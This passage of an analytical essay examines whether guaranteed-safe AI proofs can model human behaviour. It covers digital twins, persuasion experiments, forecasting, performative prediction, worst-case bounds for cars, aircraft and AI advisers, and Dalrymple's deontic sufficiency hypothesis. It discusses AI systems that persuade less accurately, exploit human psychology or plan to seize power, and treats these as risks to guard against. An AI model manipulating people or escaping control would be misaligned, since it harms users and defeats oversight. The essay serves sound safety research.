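The simulation based on interviews and surveys came fairly close to matching the participants' own consistency. But it did no better than one based on demographic facts alone when the participants played economic games for real money, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21 on the same measure. The simulated people also behaved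 too rationally, and using interviews and surveys didn't correct this.

The game results are more relevant to a bank run than the survey results, because a depositor in Diamond and Dybvig's model has money at stake and must guess what others will do, like the players in several of these games. Two hours of interviews helped predict people's views on religion and politics, but not how they would act in such a situation.

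In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated individuals, known as digital twins, each from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the twins and the people 19 new studies with 164 outcomes in total. They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83.

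The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no personal information, and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts. The detailed answers helped more with predicting differences between people, raising the correlation between simulated and real answers from about 0.15 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome.

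*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a later test with personality questionnaires, found the same problem. Many models had low average errors because they stayed near the typical answer. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though only for some traits. A verifier can't rely on a low average error, because a panic may start with people who react unusually.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual differences partly cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. That could help a company decide which messages to test on real people. But the model still missed about a sixth of the possible score, even though it only had to predict which group would score higher.

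### Predicting how people respond to AI

Persuasion experiments directly measure an AI system's effect on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it instructions on how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising arguments and using larger models made less difference. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

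A world model could use these regularities. For example, a developer could predict that extra training in persuasion will probably change more opinions than adding the user's age and income to the prompt.

The size of the effect is harder to generalise from one setting to another. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points, so an upper limit for Poland based on the American results would have been less than half the actual effect.

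An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. A mean shift of 3.9 points could arise if everyone moved by 3.9 points, or if one person in 20 moved by 78 and the rest didn't move. A specification against manipulation might be meant to prevent the second case, where a small group's opinions are transformed. Measuring opinions before and after the conversation helps to distinguish the two cases, but Park and colleagues' retest shows that some people would have changed their answers anyway.

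### Forecasting societies

Social scientists have a poor record of forecasting societal change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of researchers received past data on trends in the United States, such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and forecast each month of the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and in the second, 120 teams made 546. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the historical average would continue, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

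Forecasters selected for their track records do better, and AI systems now nearly match them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions about subjects such as elections, company results and the economy. If an event happens, the AI team's score for a yes-or-no question is

*100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability).*

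A negative score therefore means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the AI team did. The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer. If every question had that score, the AI team would have given each actual outcome 99.7% of the probability the professionals gave it. The difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

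In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute also concludes that, on its own set of test questions, AI has probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

A logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to something that then happens, so these results are evidence of calibration as well as accuracy. They make AI forecasters a sensible source of probabilities for a world model. But a tie with the professionals doesn't show how often either team is badly wrong. Metaculus would need thousands of questions with forecasts of one in a thousand to check whether such events happen that rarely, and its spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions in total.

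Metaculus questions also differ from those a verifier has to answer. Forecasters on Metaculus can predict whether a bank will fail by June and check the answer in June. A verifier has to predict whether the bank would fail if a chatbot sent a particular message, and if the message is never sent, no one learns whether the prediction was right.

A statistical method called conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a proven bound on its next one. Suppose a model has made 999 predictions, and an analyst ranks its errors from smallest to largest. If the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, there is at least a 95% chance that the next error will be no larger than the 950th in the ranking. This holds for any model, including one that nobody understands. However, the guarantee can fail if people behave differently after the model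 comes into use, because the new cases may not be exchangeable with the old ones. Limiting the chance of an error above the bound to one in a million would need about a million past cases.

### Dense crowds

Physical models of people work best when people have almost no freedom to move. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed from above the thousands of people who pack into a square in Pamplona, Spain, every July for the opening of the San Fermín festival (*Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*). Once the crowd was dense enough, groups of hundreds began to move together in loops, each lasting about 18 seconds, without anyone leading or coordinating them.

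The researchers built a mechanical model that treats the crowd as a continuous material with unusual frictional forces. It reproduced the loops without representing what people were thinking. They found the same kind of motion in footage from the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, where a crush killed 21 people. They suggest that organisers could watch for the first small oscillations as a warning.

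This is a success for the physical approach in dealing with a harm that kills people. It works for much the same reason as limits on a robot's contact force. A person squeezed from all sides moves when her neighbours push, whatever she believes or wants.

Even so, the model falls short of Level 4, because nobody has derived it from more basic physics. Gu and colleagues inferred the forces from their films, guided by general principles of symmetry, rather than from the mechanics of muscles and bones. Their model also begins with a crowd that has already gathered. It can describe how pressure moves through the square, but it can't predict whether a false report of gunfire will make everyone run for one exit.

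In looser crowds, people's expectations affect their movement. In *Universal Power Law Governing Pedestrian Interactions*, Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014) found that how strongly two walkers avoid each other depends more on how soon they would collide if they kept going than on how far apart they are. An instrument can calculate that time from positions and speeds, so the law is physical in form. But it holds because people look ahead and prefer not to bump into one another, and it would not describe someone who wants contact, such as a pickpocket.

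### People react to the model

People may change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction, or when someone acts on it, whereas a steel beam doesn't become weaker because an engineer publishes an estimate of its strength.

#### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that governments could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. A simple version of the relationship, with illustrative numbers, is

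*unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),*

with all quantities in per cent. If people expect 2% inflation and the government produces 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. One reason might be that employers see their prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed. But once people expect 4%, workers ask for higher wages and unemployment returns to 5%. An economist who had only data from years when people expected 2% would have seen a reliable relationship, and a government that relied on it would have destroyed it.

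Lucas concluded that a model fitted to behaviour under one policy can't be trusted to predict behaviour under another. He proposed modelling what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and working out from that how people would adapt. This works only if those things stay the same, which is difficult to guarantee for a chatbot that can influence preferences. Releasing a widely used AI system is a change of policy in Lucas's sense, because it changes what people can expect from one another. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars follows the same pattern.

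#### Looping effects

People also react to the categories experts put them in. The philosopher Ian Hacking called these reactions looping effects. His best-known example is multiple personality disorder. In *Making Up People*, he describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970. The early patients had two or three personalities. As the diagnosis became famous, more unhappy people showed the symptoms, and within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. Psychiatrists then revised their description of the disorder to fit the new patients.

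Critics have replied that other living things change too, as when bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs that doctors choose after identifying them. Hacking accepted that microbes respond to what people do, but said they do so without being aware of how people classify them. Biologists can therefore study how resistance spreads without accounting for any such awareness, whereas a world model that covers patients would have to include what they know about psychiatry, which may include knowledge of the model itself.

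A safety specification could cause a similar loop. If a law required chatbots to avoid users whom a test labelled "highly suggestible", some people might learn to avoid the label to keep their access, and others might start to doubt their own judgement because they had been given it. The test's original error rate would then no longer apply.

#### When retraining settles down

People can sometimes be predicted even when they react to the predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a model and the people it affects reach a stable state. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

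In *Performative Prediction*, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution *D(θ)*. The developer repeatedly deploys the model, collects new data and retrains the model on them. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would leave it unchanged.

Let *s* be the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning the greatest distance that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

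*s < γ / β.*

Here γ measures how strongly the loss function (the formula that penalises errors) curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge when the condition doesn't hold. For a model that predicts a single number and is penalised by its squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is *s* < 1.

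Suppose a bank uses one predicted default rate, *p*, for a group of borrowers, and its interest charges make the actual rate 0.05 + 0.5*p*, a sensitivity of 0.5. If the bank first predicts 5%, it observes 7.5%. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, then observes 8.75%. With further retraining, the figures approach 10%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. If the actual rate were 0.05 + 1.2*p*, a sensitivity of 1.2, a prediction of 5% would lead to 11%, then 18.2%, then 26.8%, and each retraining would push the rate higher until every borrower defaulted.

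At that point the prediction would be perfectly accurate, but the result may still be disastrous for the borrowers, because stability only means that a model fits the data it helps to create.

In some cases, no published prediction can be right. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that also fits a bank regulator. Suppose the regulator publishes the probability of a run. If it is 50% or more, the government guarantees all deposits and no run occurs. If it is below 50%, the government does nothing and a run occurs. A regulator who retrains the forecasting model on each result will alternate for ever between predicting a certain run and predicting no run, and will be wrong each time.

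In this example, a tiny change in the prediction reverses the outcome, so no finite *s* describes the sensitivity. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes later extensions of the stability results to several models that retrain at once and to people who influence one another through networks. These extensions still need limits on how strongly the data respond. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) says that standard results require the sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps are common in practice and can quickly destabilise the process. Bank runs involve such a jump, at 60 expected withdrawals in the simple model with 100 depositors.

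The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. People who remember the first occasion may react differently on the second. Before using the theorem to justify trusting a model that affects the people it describes, a developer would have to measure *s* for those people and show that it won't change.

### Whether dangerous AI implies predictable people

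Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They add that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. But they reject the conclusion that the world is too complex to model usefully. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If a system can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

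The argument is strongest for a plan to seize power, which may need hundreds of steps to go right. It is weaker for a bank run that a chatbot causes by mistake, because an accident doesn't require a plan or accurate predictions.

A manipulator has an easier task than a verifier. A fraudster who approaches 100 people and deceives one has succeeded, without having to predict which one, and can change the story in response to each person's reactions. A proof that nobody will be deceived has to cover all 100 people and every version of the story in advance. A highly successful manipulator would therefore show that some people are predictable enough to exploit, but not that anyone can bound the behaviour of all of them.

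Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test record whose assumptions nobody has written down. If a proof covers a payment system's software and hardware but rests on a stated assumption about how many customers will panic, regulators know which part to doubt. But stating the assumption doesn't show how often it will be wrong. Without that error rate, a proof can't rely on a prediction of customers' behaviour and has to allow for anything they might do.

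## Allowing for every possible human response

A proof that covers everything people could do doesn't have to predict what they will do. Engineers already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. For example, they show that a bridge will hold even when it is full of the heaviest lorries the law allows, so they don't have to forecast each day's traffic. A proof about people would need only limits on their behaviour, which may be easier to establish than the error rate of a psychological model.

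Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to allow for every possible human response. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the safety specification for every combination of those behaviours. The model stays readable because it sets limits on what people can do, such as "nobody on foot moves faster than 3 metres per second", without explaining why they go where they go. Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, has also written that it would probably be better to leave human behaviour out of the world model where possible.

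### The form of the guarantee

A behaviour *h* is a rule that takes everything a person has seen and done so far and gives the probabilities of what that person does next. Let *H* be the set of behaviours that the world model allows, and δ the highest acceptable probability of harm. The AI system passes if

*for every h in H, the probability of harm is at most δ.*

If several people are involved, *h* is a combination of behaviours, one for each person. The model assigns no probabilities to the members of *H*, so the verifier has to assume the worst one will occur. A single bad member is enough to make the system fail, however unlikely it seems.

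The system also has to pass without knowing which *h* it faces. Each patient may have some dose of a drug that is harmless to them, but a machine that gives every patient the same dose must use one that is harmless to all of them.

Bounds can replace predictions in other complicated fields too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that proving a new virus harmless takes much less than the whole-body simulation critics have in mind. A verifier could model how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a tiny patch of membrane, and check whether any pair would let the virus into the cell. If none would, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to predict symptoms such as how often a patient would cough. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann also concedes that the wider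 defence system she builds on this idea is too hard for current technology.

The proteins on human cells form a finite list that biologists can work through. Whether anyone can make a similar list of human responses depends on how the harm happens.

### A pedestrian near a moving car

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

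*distance = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 13.3 metres*

*time = 0.5 + 10 / 6 ≈ 2.2 seconds.*

If nobody on foot moves faster than 3 metres per second, a pedestrian covers at most about 6.5 metres in that time. Anyone further than that from the 13.3-metre strip of road ahead therefore can't get in the car's way before it stops.

At every moment, the controller checks whether the car could drive on a little longer and still stop before anyone could reach its path. If so, the car drives on, and if not, it brakes. As long as the car starts with nobody too close, it never hits a pedestrian while moving.

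*H* contains every way of walking or running below the limit. The pedestrian may be drunk, distracted or determined to be hit, and the proof still holds, because no state of mind can push a pedestrian's speed above the limit. A limit of 3 metres per second is too low for a general guarantee, since many people can run faster, but it is easy to correct. The fastest sprinters reach about 12.5 metres per second, and with that limit the 6.5 metres become 27. Measurements of running speed can support the new limit without psychological evidence.

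The proof also has to cover only a short time ahead. A bound for a whole hour would be useless, since a pedestrian moving at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within almost 11 kilometres by then. A short period is enough because the car's sensors measure everyone's position again many times a second and the car can always fall back on braking. Ammann describes a general design of this kind, known as the black-box simplex architecture. A simple, trusted controller stands by while an advanced one runs the system, and the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the simple one can recover.

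Allowing for every possible human response would force a car to drive very slowly. People on a city street often stand two metres from a car's path. At 3 metres per second, they could step into it after 0.67 seconds, and the car would take 0.5 seconds of that time to react. To stop in time, it could drive at no more than 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. Hardly any of those people are about to step into the road, but *H* still allows for it.

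### Reasonable road users

Human drivers routinely pass pedestrians at a distance of two metres because they assume that people won't suddenly jump out. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) argue that driving becomes impossible for anyone who must allow for the extreme worst case, so a careful driver makes "reasonable" assumptions about how badly others might behave. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, expresses such assumptions mathematically and formalises the legal duty of care. It is meant to be useful as well as safe. A car that never affected other road users, for example, could change lanes only if the gap was so large that nobody behind had to slow down, and it would block traffic.

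The rule for following another car shows what such an assumption is worth. For two cars at the same speed *v*, the required gap is

*v·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − v² / 2B.*

Here ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, and *b* is the least it brakes afterwards. *B* is the hardest that the car in front might brake, and it is the only term about somebody else's behaviour. With illustrative values of 20 metres per second for *v*, 0.5 seconds for ρ, and 2 and 6 metres per second squared for *a* and *b*, the results are:

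| Hardest braking by the car in front | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour, if each is 5 metres long |
|---|---|---|
| 8 metres per second squared | 22 metres | 2,670 |
| 10 metres per second squared | 27 metres | 2,250 |
| Instant stop | 47 metres | 1,380 |

A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost instantly, so the shortest gap doesn't cover that case. Leaving that case out of *H* lets nearly twice as many cars use the road.

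In return, the conclusion is weaker. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) states, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do, that no single vehicle can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour, and reports that they promise self-driving cars will never *cause* an accident. It also describes a related method that calculates where other road users might go in the next second or two, excluding any behaviour that would make them solely responsible for a crash.

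*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a formal introduction to the model, states that each rule must guarantee that the car acts responsibly, and that the proof of safety assumes the other vehicles do so too. The principles of responsibility are informal, and someone has to translate them into exact conditions for each driving situation.

In principle there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. But *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the distinction between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The formula for the gap contains only times, speeds and accelerations, yet whoever sets *B* at 8 instead of 10 decides which drivers the car behind need not protect itself against. A specification written entirely in physical terms can therefore still contain a social judgement in one of its constants.

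Engineers can at least check this judgement by recording how hard drivers brake on real roads. Courts and insurers also give people a reason to behave as the model assumes.

### Pilots who follow the advice

A collision-avoidance system for aircraft depends more directly on people, because it works by telling pilots what to do. The verification of one such system, ACAS X, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to its advice. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same height, 25 seconds from meeting. The system tells the first to climb and the second to descend. Each crew takes five seconds to respond, and for simplicity, suppose their aircraft then reaches a climb or descent rate of 7.5 metres per second instantly.

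| What the second crew does | Vertical distance when they pass |
|---|---|
| Descends, as advised | 300 metres |
| Stays level | 150 metres |
| Climbs | 0 metres |

If *H* includes the third row, nobody can prove this advice safe.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided in this way above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS signalled the crew of a Russian passenger jet to climb and the crew of a cargo jet to descend. But an air traffic controller, who had noticed the danger late and didn't know what TCAS was advising, had told the passenger jet's crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

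A better model of how pilots think might not have predicted what the Russian crew did, because they had received contradictory instructions from two sources and the rules of the time did not make clear which took priority. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise, and engineers have improved the system's ability to reverse its advice when one crew doesn't comply.

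The aviation authorities made an assumption about pilots more accurate by changing what pilots do. The authorities could do this because pilots are a small profession with licences, simulators and regular tests, whereas the general public receives no training in how to respond to a chatbot.

### An AI adviser and its reader

Suppose an AI system answers questions about health and money. The proof again needs a set *H*, this time of readers' responses.

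Let *H* contain every possible response to every message. For any message the system might send, *H* then includes a reader who reacts disastrously, for instance by swallowing a bottle of pills after a reminder to drink more water, so no message passes. Silence also fails, because *H* includes a reader who swallows the pills after receiving no answer. The specification can avoid failing silence by counting only harm that would not have happened if the system had done nothing, a kind of comparison that Dalrymple allows. Silence then passes by definition, but every message still fails.

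Tolerating small risks barely changes the result. If the system answers a question with probability *q* and otherwise stays silent, the worst reader in *H* comes to harm after any answer and never after silence, so the probability of harm is *q*. If the tolerated probability δ is one in a million, the system could answer only one question in a million.

So somebody has to narrow *H*. One candidate assumption is that no reader takes more than twice the recommended dose. It has the same form as the limit on pedestrians' speed, but much weaker support. Muscles limit how fast people can run, however fast they want to go, but nothing comparable stops a reader from taking a third tablet. Some people do take overdoses, so the assumption is false as it stands.

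Another candidate is "at most one reader in 10,000 reacts harmfully to any message on this list". This could be true, but it is an error rate for a model of people, and such rates are hard to measure. Either way, narrowing the set of responses depends on an unverified claim about psychology, and the proof's conclusion is no more reliable than that claim.

The adviser also has no equivalent of the car's sensors or brakes. A camera can show where a pedestrian is, but no sensor shows what a reader has come to believe. Once someone has read a message, the adviser can't withdraw it, and the reader may act on it weeks later.

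### The challenge to model human psychology

Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her article expected the approach to fail on this problem. The commenter asked for a sketch of either "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes every way people might respond, or a specification that would stop AI systems from exploiting people's psychology.

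The commenter was probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The commenter mentions spending part of a PhD on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, and Shah began his PhD in that field, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's profile *Rohin Shah*. The commenter allowed that developers could avoid the problem by not building such systems, or by using them only for tasks where someone can prove that a solution is correct and unique. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the second option would leave, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

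Another commenter offered an answer to the main question, based on Ammann's article. It assumes that people are safe from any manipulation attempt using fewer than *N* bits of information, so an AI system could give a person a limited number of yes-or-no answers. The same commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. It would also have to depend on time, since 1,000 bits of manipulation in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. This approach replaces a theory of the mind with a single number, as a bound should. But the number is again a claim about psychology, and restricting what an AI may say doesn't limit what the reader does with it. For example, a one-bit answer can do damage if the reader asked whether to sell their house and buy a particular share.

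Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, was harsher, calling it "risible" to claim that sound approximations are feasible unless they are vacuous, meaning that they allow for so many possibilities that they rule out everything useful. He asked for a demonstration project. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test the idea. ARIA's programme has since moved towards software and infrastructure, so it is unlikely to test a model of psychology soon.

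Caution alone achieves little, according to a comment on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In its example, an AI system writes code that might contain a security flaw nobody knows about. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from safe code, a cautious verifier has to block all of it, so the model's value depends on its ability to make that distinction, however cautious it is.

The same is true of advice. A sound model that can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones has to reject them all. To accept the harmless ones, it must include information about how people respond, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary. The pedestrian case avoids this problem because distance alone separates many safe situations from the dangerous ones.

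### How much pessimism is appropriate

Researchers in control engineering have worked on this trade-off for decades, mostly for vehicles and robots. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, want to extend these engineering methods to conversations. They treat a conversation as a feedback loop in which each output of the AI system changes what the person believes and does, and the person's actions influence the next output. They define safety to mean that the person's critical needs are always met. These needs are hard constraints, unlike the person's values, which the system tries to serve as well as it can.

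In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Advice to take a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may pick a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A safety filter would predict this danger and change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl". Similarly, a car has to brake well before it reaches a traffic jam, because a moment later it would be too late.

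The mathematics gives the person an internal state, made up of beliefs and intentions, which the AI system can't observe. After each exchange,

*next internal state = f(current internal state, AI's output, person's action, person's observations).*

The person and the system both change the outside world through their actions. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that, because the system is uncertain about the person's internal state, it should have to ensure safety for "any conceivable human behavior", including "appropriately pessimistic" cases.

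The difficulty lies in the word "appropriately". Engineers normally specify an operational design domain, which lists the conditions and behaviours under which a system should be safe. For aircraft collision avoidance, it limits the thrust and angle of attack each aircraft can use, and the analysis assumes the worst within those limits. Without a good model of people, the safest choice is always to assume their worst possible behaviour, but this often makes machines overcautious even in ordinary situations. Researchers have tried to derive tighter limits from hand-made models, models of how people plan, and data. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, nobody yet knows how to provide safety assurances using models of people that adapt to context and work across many situations. They suggest that generative AI could supply better models, since it can already imitate drivers, conversations and players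 of strategy games.

The paper's own example shows how much the limits on *H* matter. If *H* includes a child who ignores the words "microwave-safe", the corrected advice fails too. If *H* excludes such children, someone needs evidence that children follow the instruction. A simulator could provide some, but current simulations of individuals reproduce survey answers much better than choices with money at stake. Even if the advice never failed in a million simulated kitchens, that would still be a test result, and a proof was meant to improve on testing. The framework doesn't supply the function *f*, which is a psychological layer under another name, but it does show what a developer would have to know before claiming that a conversation is safe.

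### Where individual actions average out

Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as the control of electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out through something like the law of large numbers. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

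The law of large numbers is powerful where it applies. Suppose a million households each have a 2-kilowatt kettle, and at any given moment the chance that a household is using it is at most 5%. The chance may differ from house to house, and nobody needs to know why people want tea. If the households decide independently, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that more than 5.5% of the kettles are on:

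*probability ≤ exp(−2 × 1,000,000 × 0.005²) = exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².*

A grid that can supply 110 megawatts for kettles is therefore safe for practical purposes. The total demand is nearly certain even though each household's behavior is treated as nondeterministic.

But the calculation relies on independence. If every household has exactly a 5% chance and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the number of kettles in use is

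*√(n × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + (n − 1) × r)),*

where *n* is the number of households. With *r* = 0, this is about 218 kettles. With *r* = 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice between two neighbours, it is about 21,800, and demand above 110 megawatts becomes common. Adding more households doesn't help, because the fluctuations now grow in proportion to the total.

Shared influences of this kind existed long before AI. In July 1990, when a World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany ended, British electricity demand jumped by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers got up and switched on appliances. Grid operators can prepare for these surges after football matches because broadcasters publish their schedules.

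An AI system with many users can influence them all at once, and not on any schedule. Bajcsy and Fisac note that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within about a year of its release, and a single update can change the advice that all of a system's users receive. An AI system that runs a grid may never communicate with customers directly, but if it sets electricity prices, it still influences every household at once. If a widely used assistant warned of a medicine shortage, it could cause one, because customers would stock up. Averaging is therefore least dependable when a capable AI system reaches many people, which is also when a guarantee would be most valuable.

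A verifier can still prove a guarantee for the grid without assuming that every household acts independently. Suppose 200,000 of the million households follow the same AI assistant. The verifier can allow for any influence the assistant might have on them, including making them all switch on their kettles in the same second, which would take 400 megawatts. The other 800,000 households, if they still act independently, would almost certainly need less than 90. The operator has to plan for about 490 megawatts instead of 110, which is expensive, but the proof then holds whatever the assistant outputs. If the assistant's job is to stagger demand, a verifier could also check its program and reduce the reserve for any appliances the assistant controls directly.

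Allowing for every possible human response works for electricity demand because a kettle can't draw more than 2 kilowatts, however persuasive the assistant is. If a bank's depositors all followed the same assistant, the bank would have to hold enough cash to repay all of them, leaving it almost nothing to lend. An election has no equivalent reserve that could cover every way voters might respond.

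## Physical limits that would be sufficient for safety

Some researchers hope to find limits for AI systems that work like a kettle's power rating. These limits would be much easier to state than "no harm" but strict enough to guarantee that no harm occurs, and they would still have to leave the system useful.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, stated this hope in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that became the Safeguarded AI programme. He called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, after the philosophers' word for duties and prohibitions. It holds that there is a set of features with four properties:

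- People can understand the features.
- Each feature gives every finite trajectory in the world model a number that is zero or negative.
- If all the numbers are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity survives with its prospects intact.
- With technology that science can reach, it is feasible, with high probability, to keep all the numbers at zero.

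For an initial period, Dalrymple would score the system only on changes that its own actions cause.

He expects the features to add up to a property he calls Q, which requires more than "don't kill everyone" but far less than all of morality. Q would limit some of the worst outcomes and ensure a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compares it to the law, which has reduced harm by clearly prohibiting things that are definitely bad.

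The required minimum of good outcomes stops a system from satisfying Q by letting everyone starve. However, a standard of living is an economic quantity that depends on prices, wages and public services. Litres of clean water per person would be a physical but narrower substitute.

### Protecting hearing without a theory of music

Dalrymple's own illustration appears in an explanation of his plan by Kolly and Segerie, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound pressure level stays below 80 decibels. As a feature of a trajectory, the rule might be

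*f = min(0, 80 − loudest level in decibels).*

A conversation at 60 decibels scores 0, and a concert that reaches 105 scores −25.

A limit on loudness works because loud sound damages the inner ear regardless of the tune or what the listener thinks of it. Researchers had to study ears to set the limit, but they did not have to study composers or audiences. The limit would rule out many concerts but leave most of ordinary life unaffected. It protects only the ear, so blackmail spoken at 60 decibels would not violate it.

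According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple hoped for features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the system would have great influence all that time. But Dalrymple's draft suggests that the coalition in charge might let the system's main policy run for "some number of decades". A short list of prohibitions might be enough to prevent loss of control for three weeks, because a society is unlikely to become irreversibly dependent on an AI system that quickly, but it could well do so over 30 years.

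### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Dalrymple's main reason for optimism was work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, the interfaces that separate a person or group from its surroundings. Critch's examples in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) include a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment *t* into four parts:

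- *V*, the inside, such as a person's brain and organs
- *P*, the part of the boundary that the surroundings mostly control, such as the light reaching the eyes
- *A*, the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as the movements of the mouth and hands
- *E*, the environment

The boundary is a Markov blanket if the inside and the environment are conditionally independent given the interface, so anyone who knows the state of the interface learns nothing more about one side by examining the other. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a shorter explanation of Critch's idea, starts with a person who influences herself from one moment to the next and an environment that does the same. With a perfect blanket, all influence between the two passes through *P* and *A*.

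Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leak in bits. Infiltration at time *t* is

*I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),*

which is how much the environment reveals about the person's next state and actions to someone who already knows her current state, actions and perceptions. A similar formula measures exfiltration, the information that escapes from the inside without passing through her actions, as it would if someone could read her mind.

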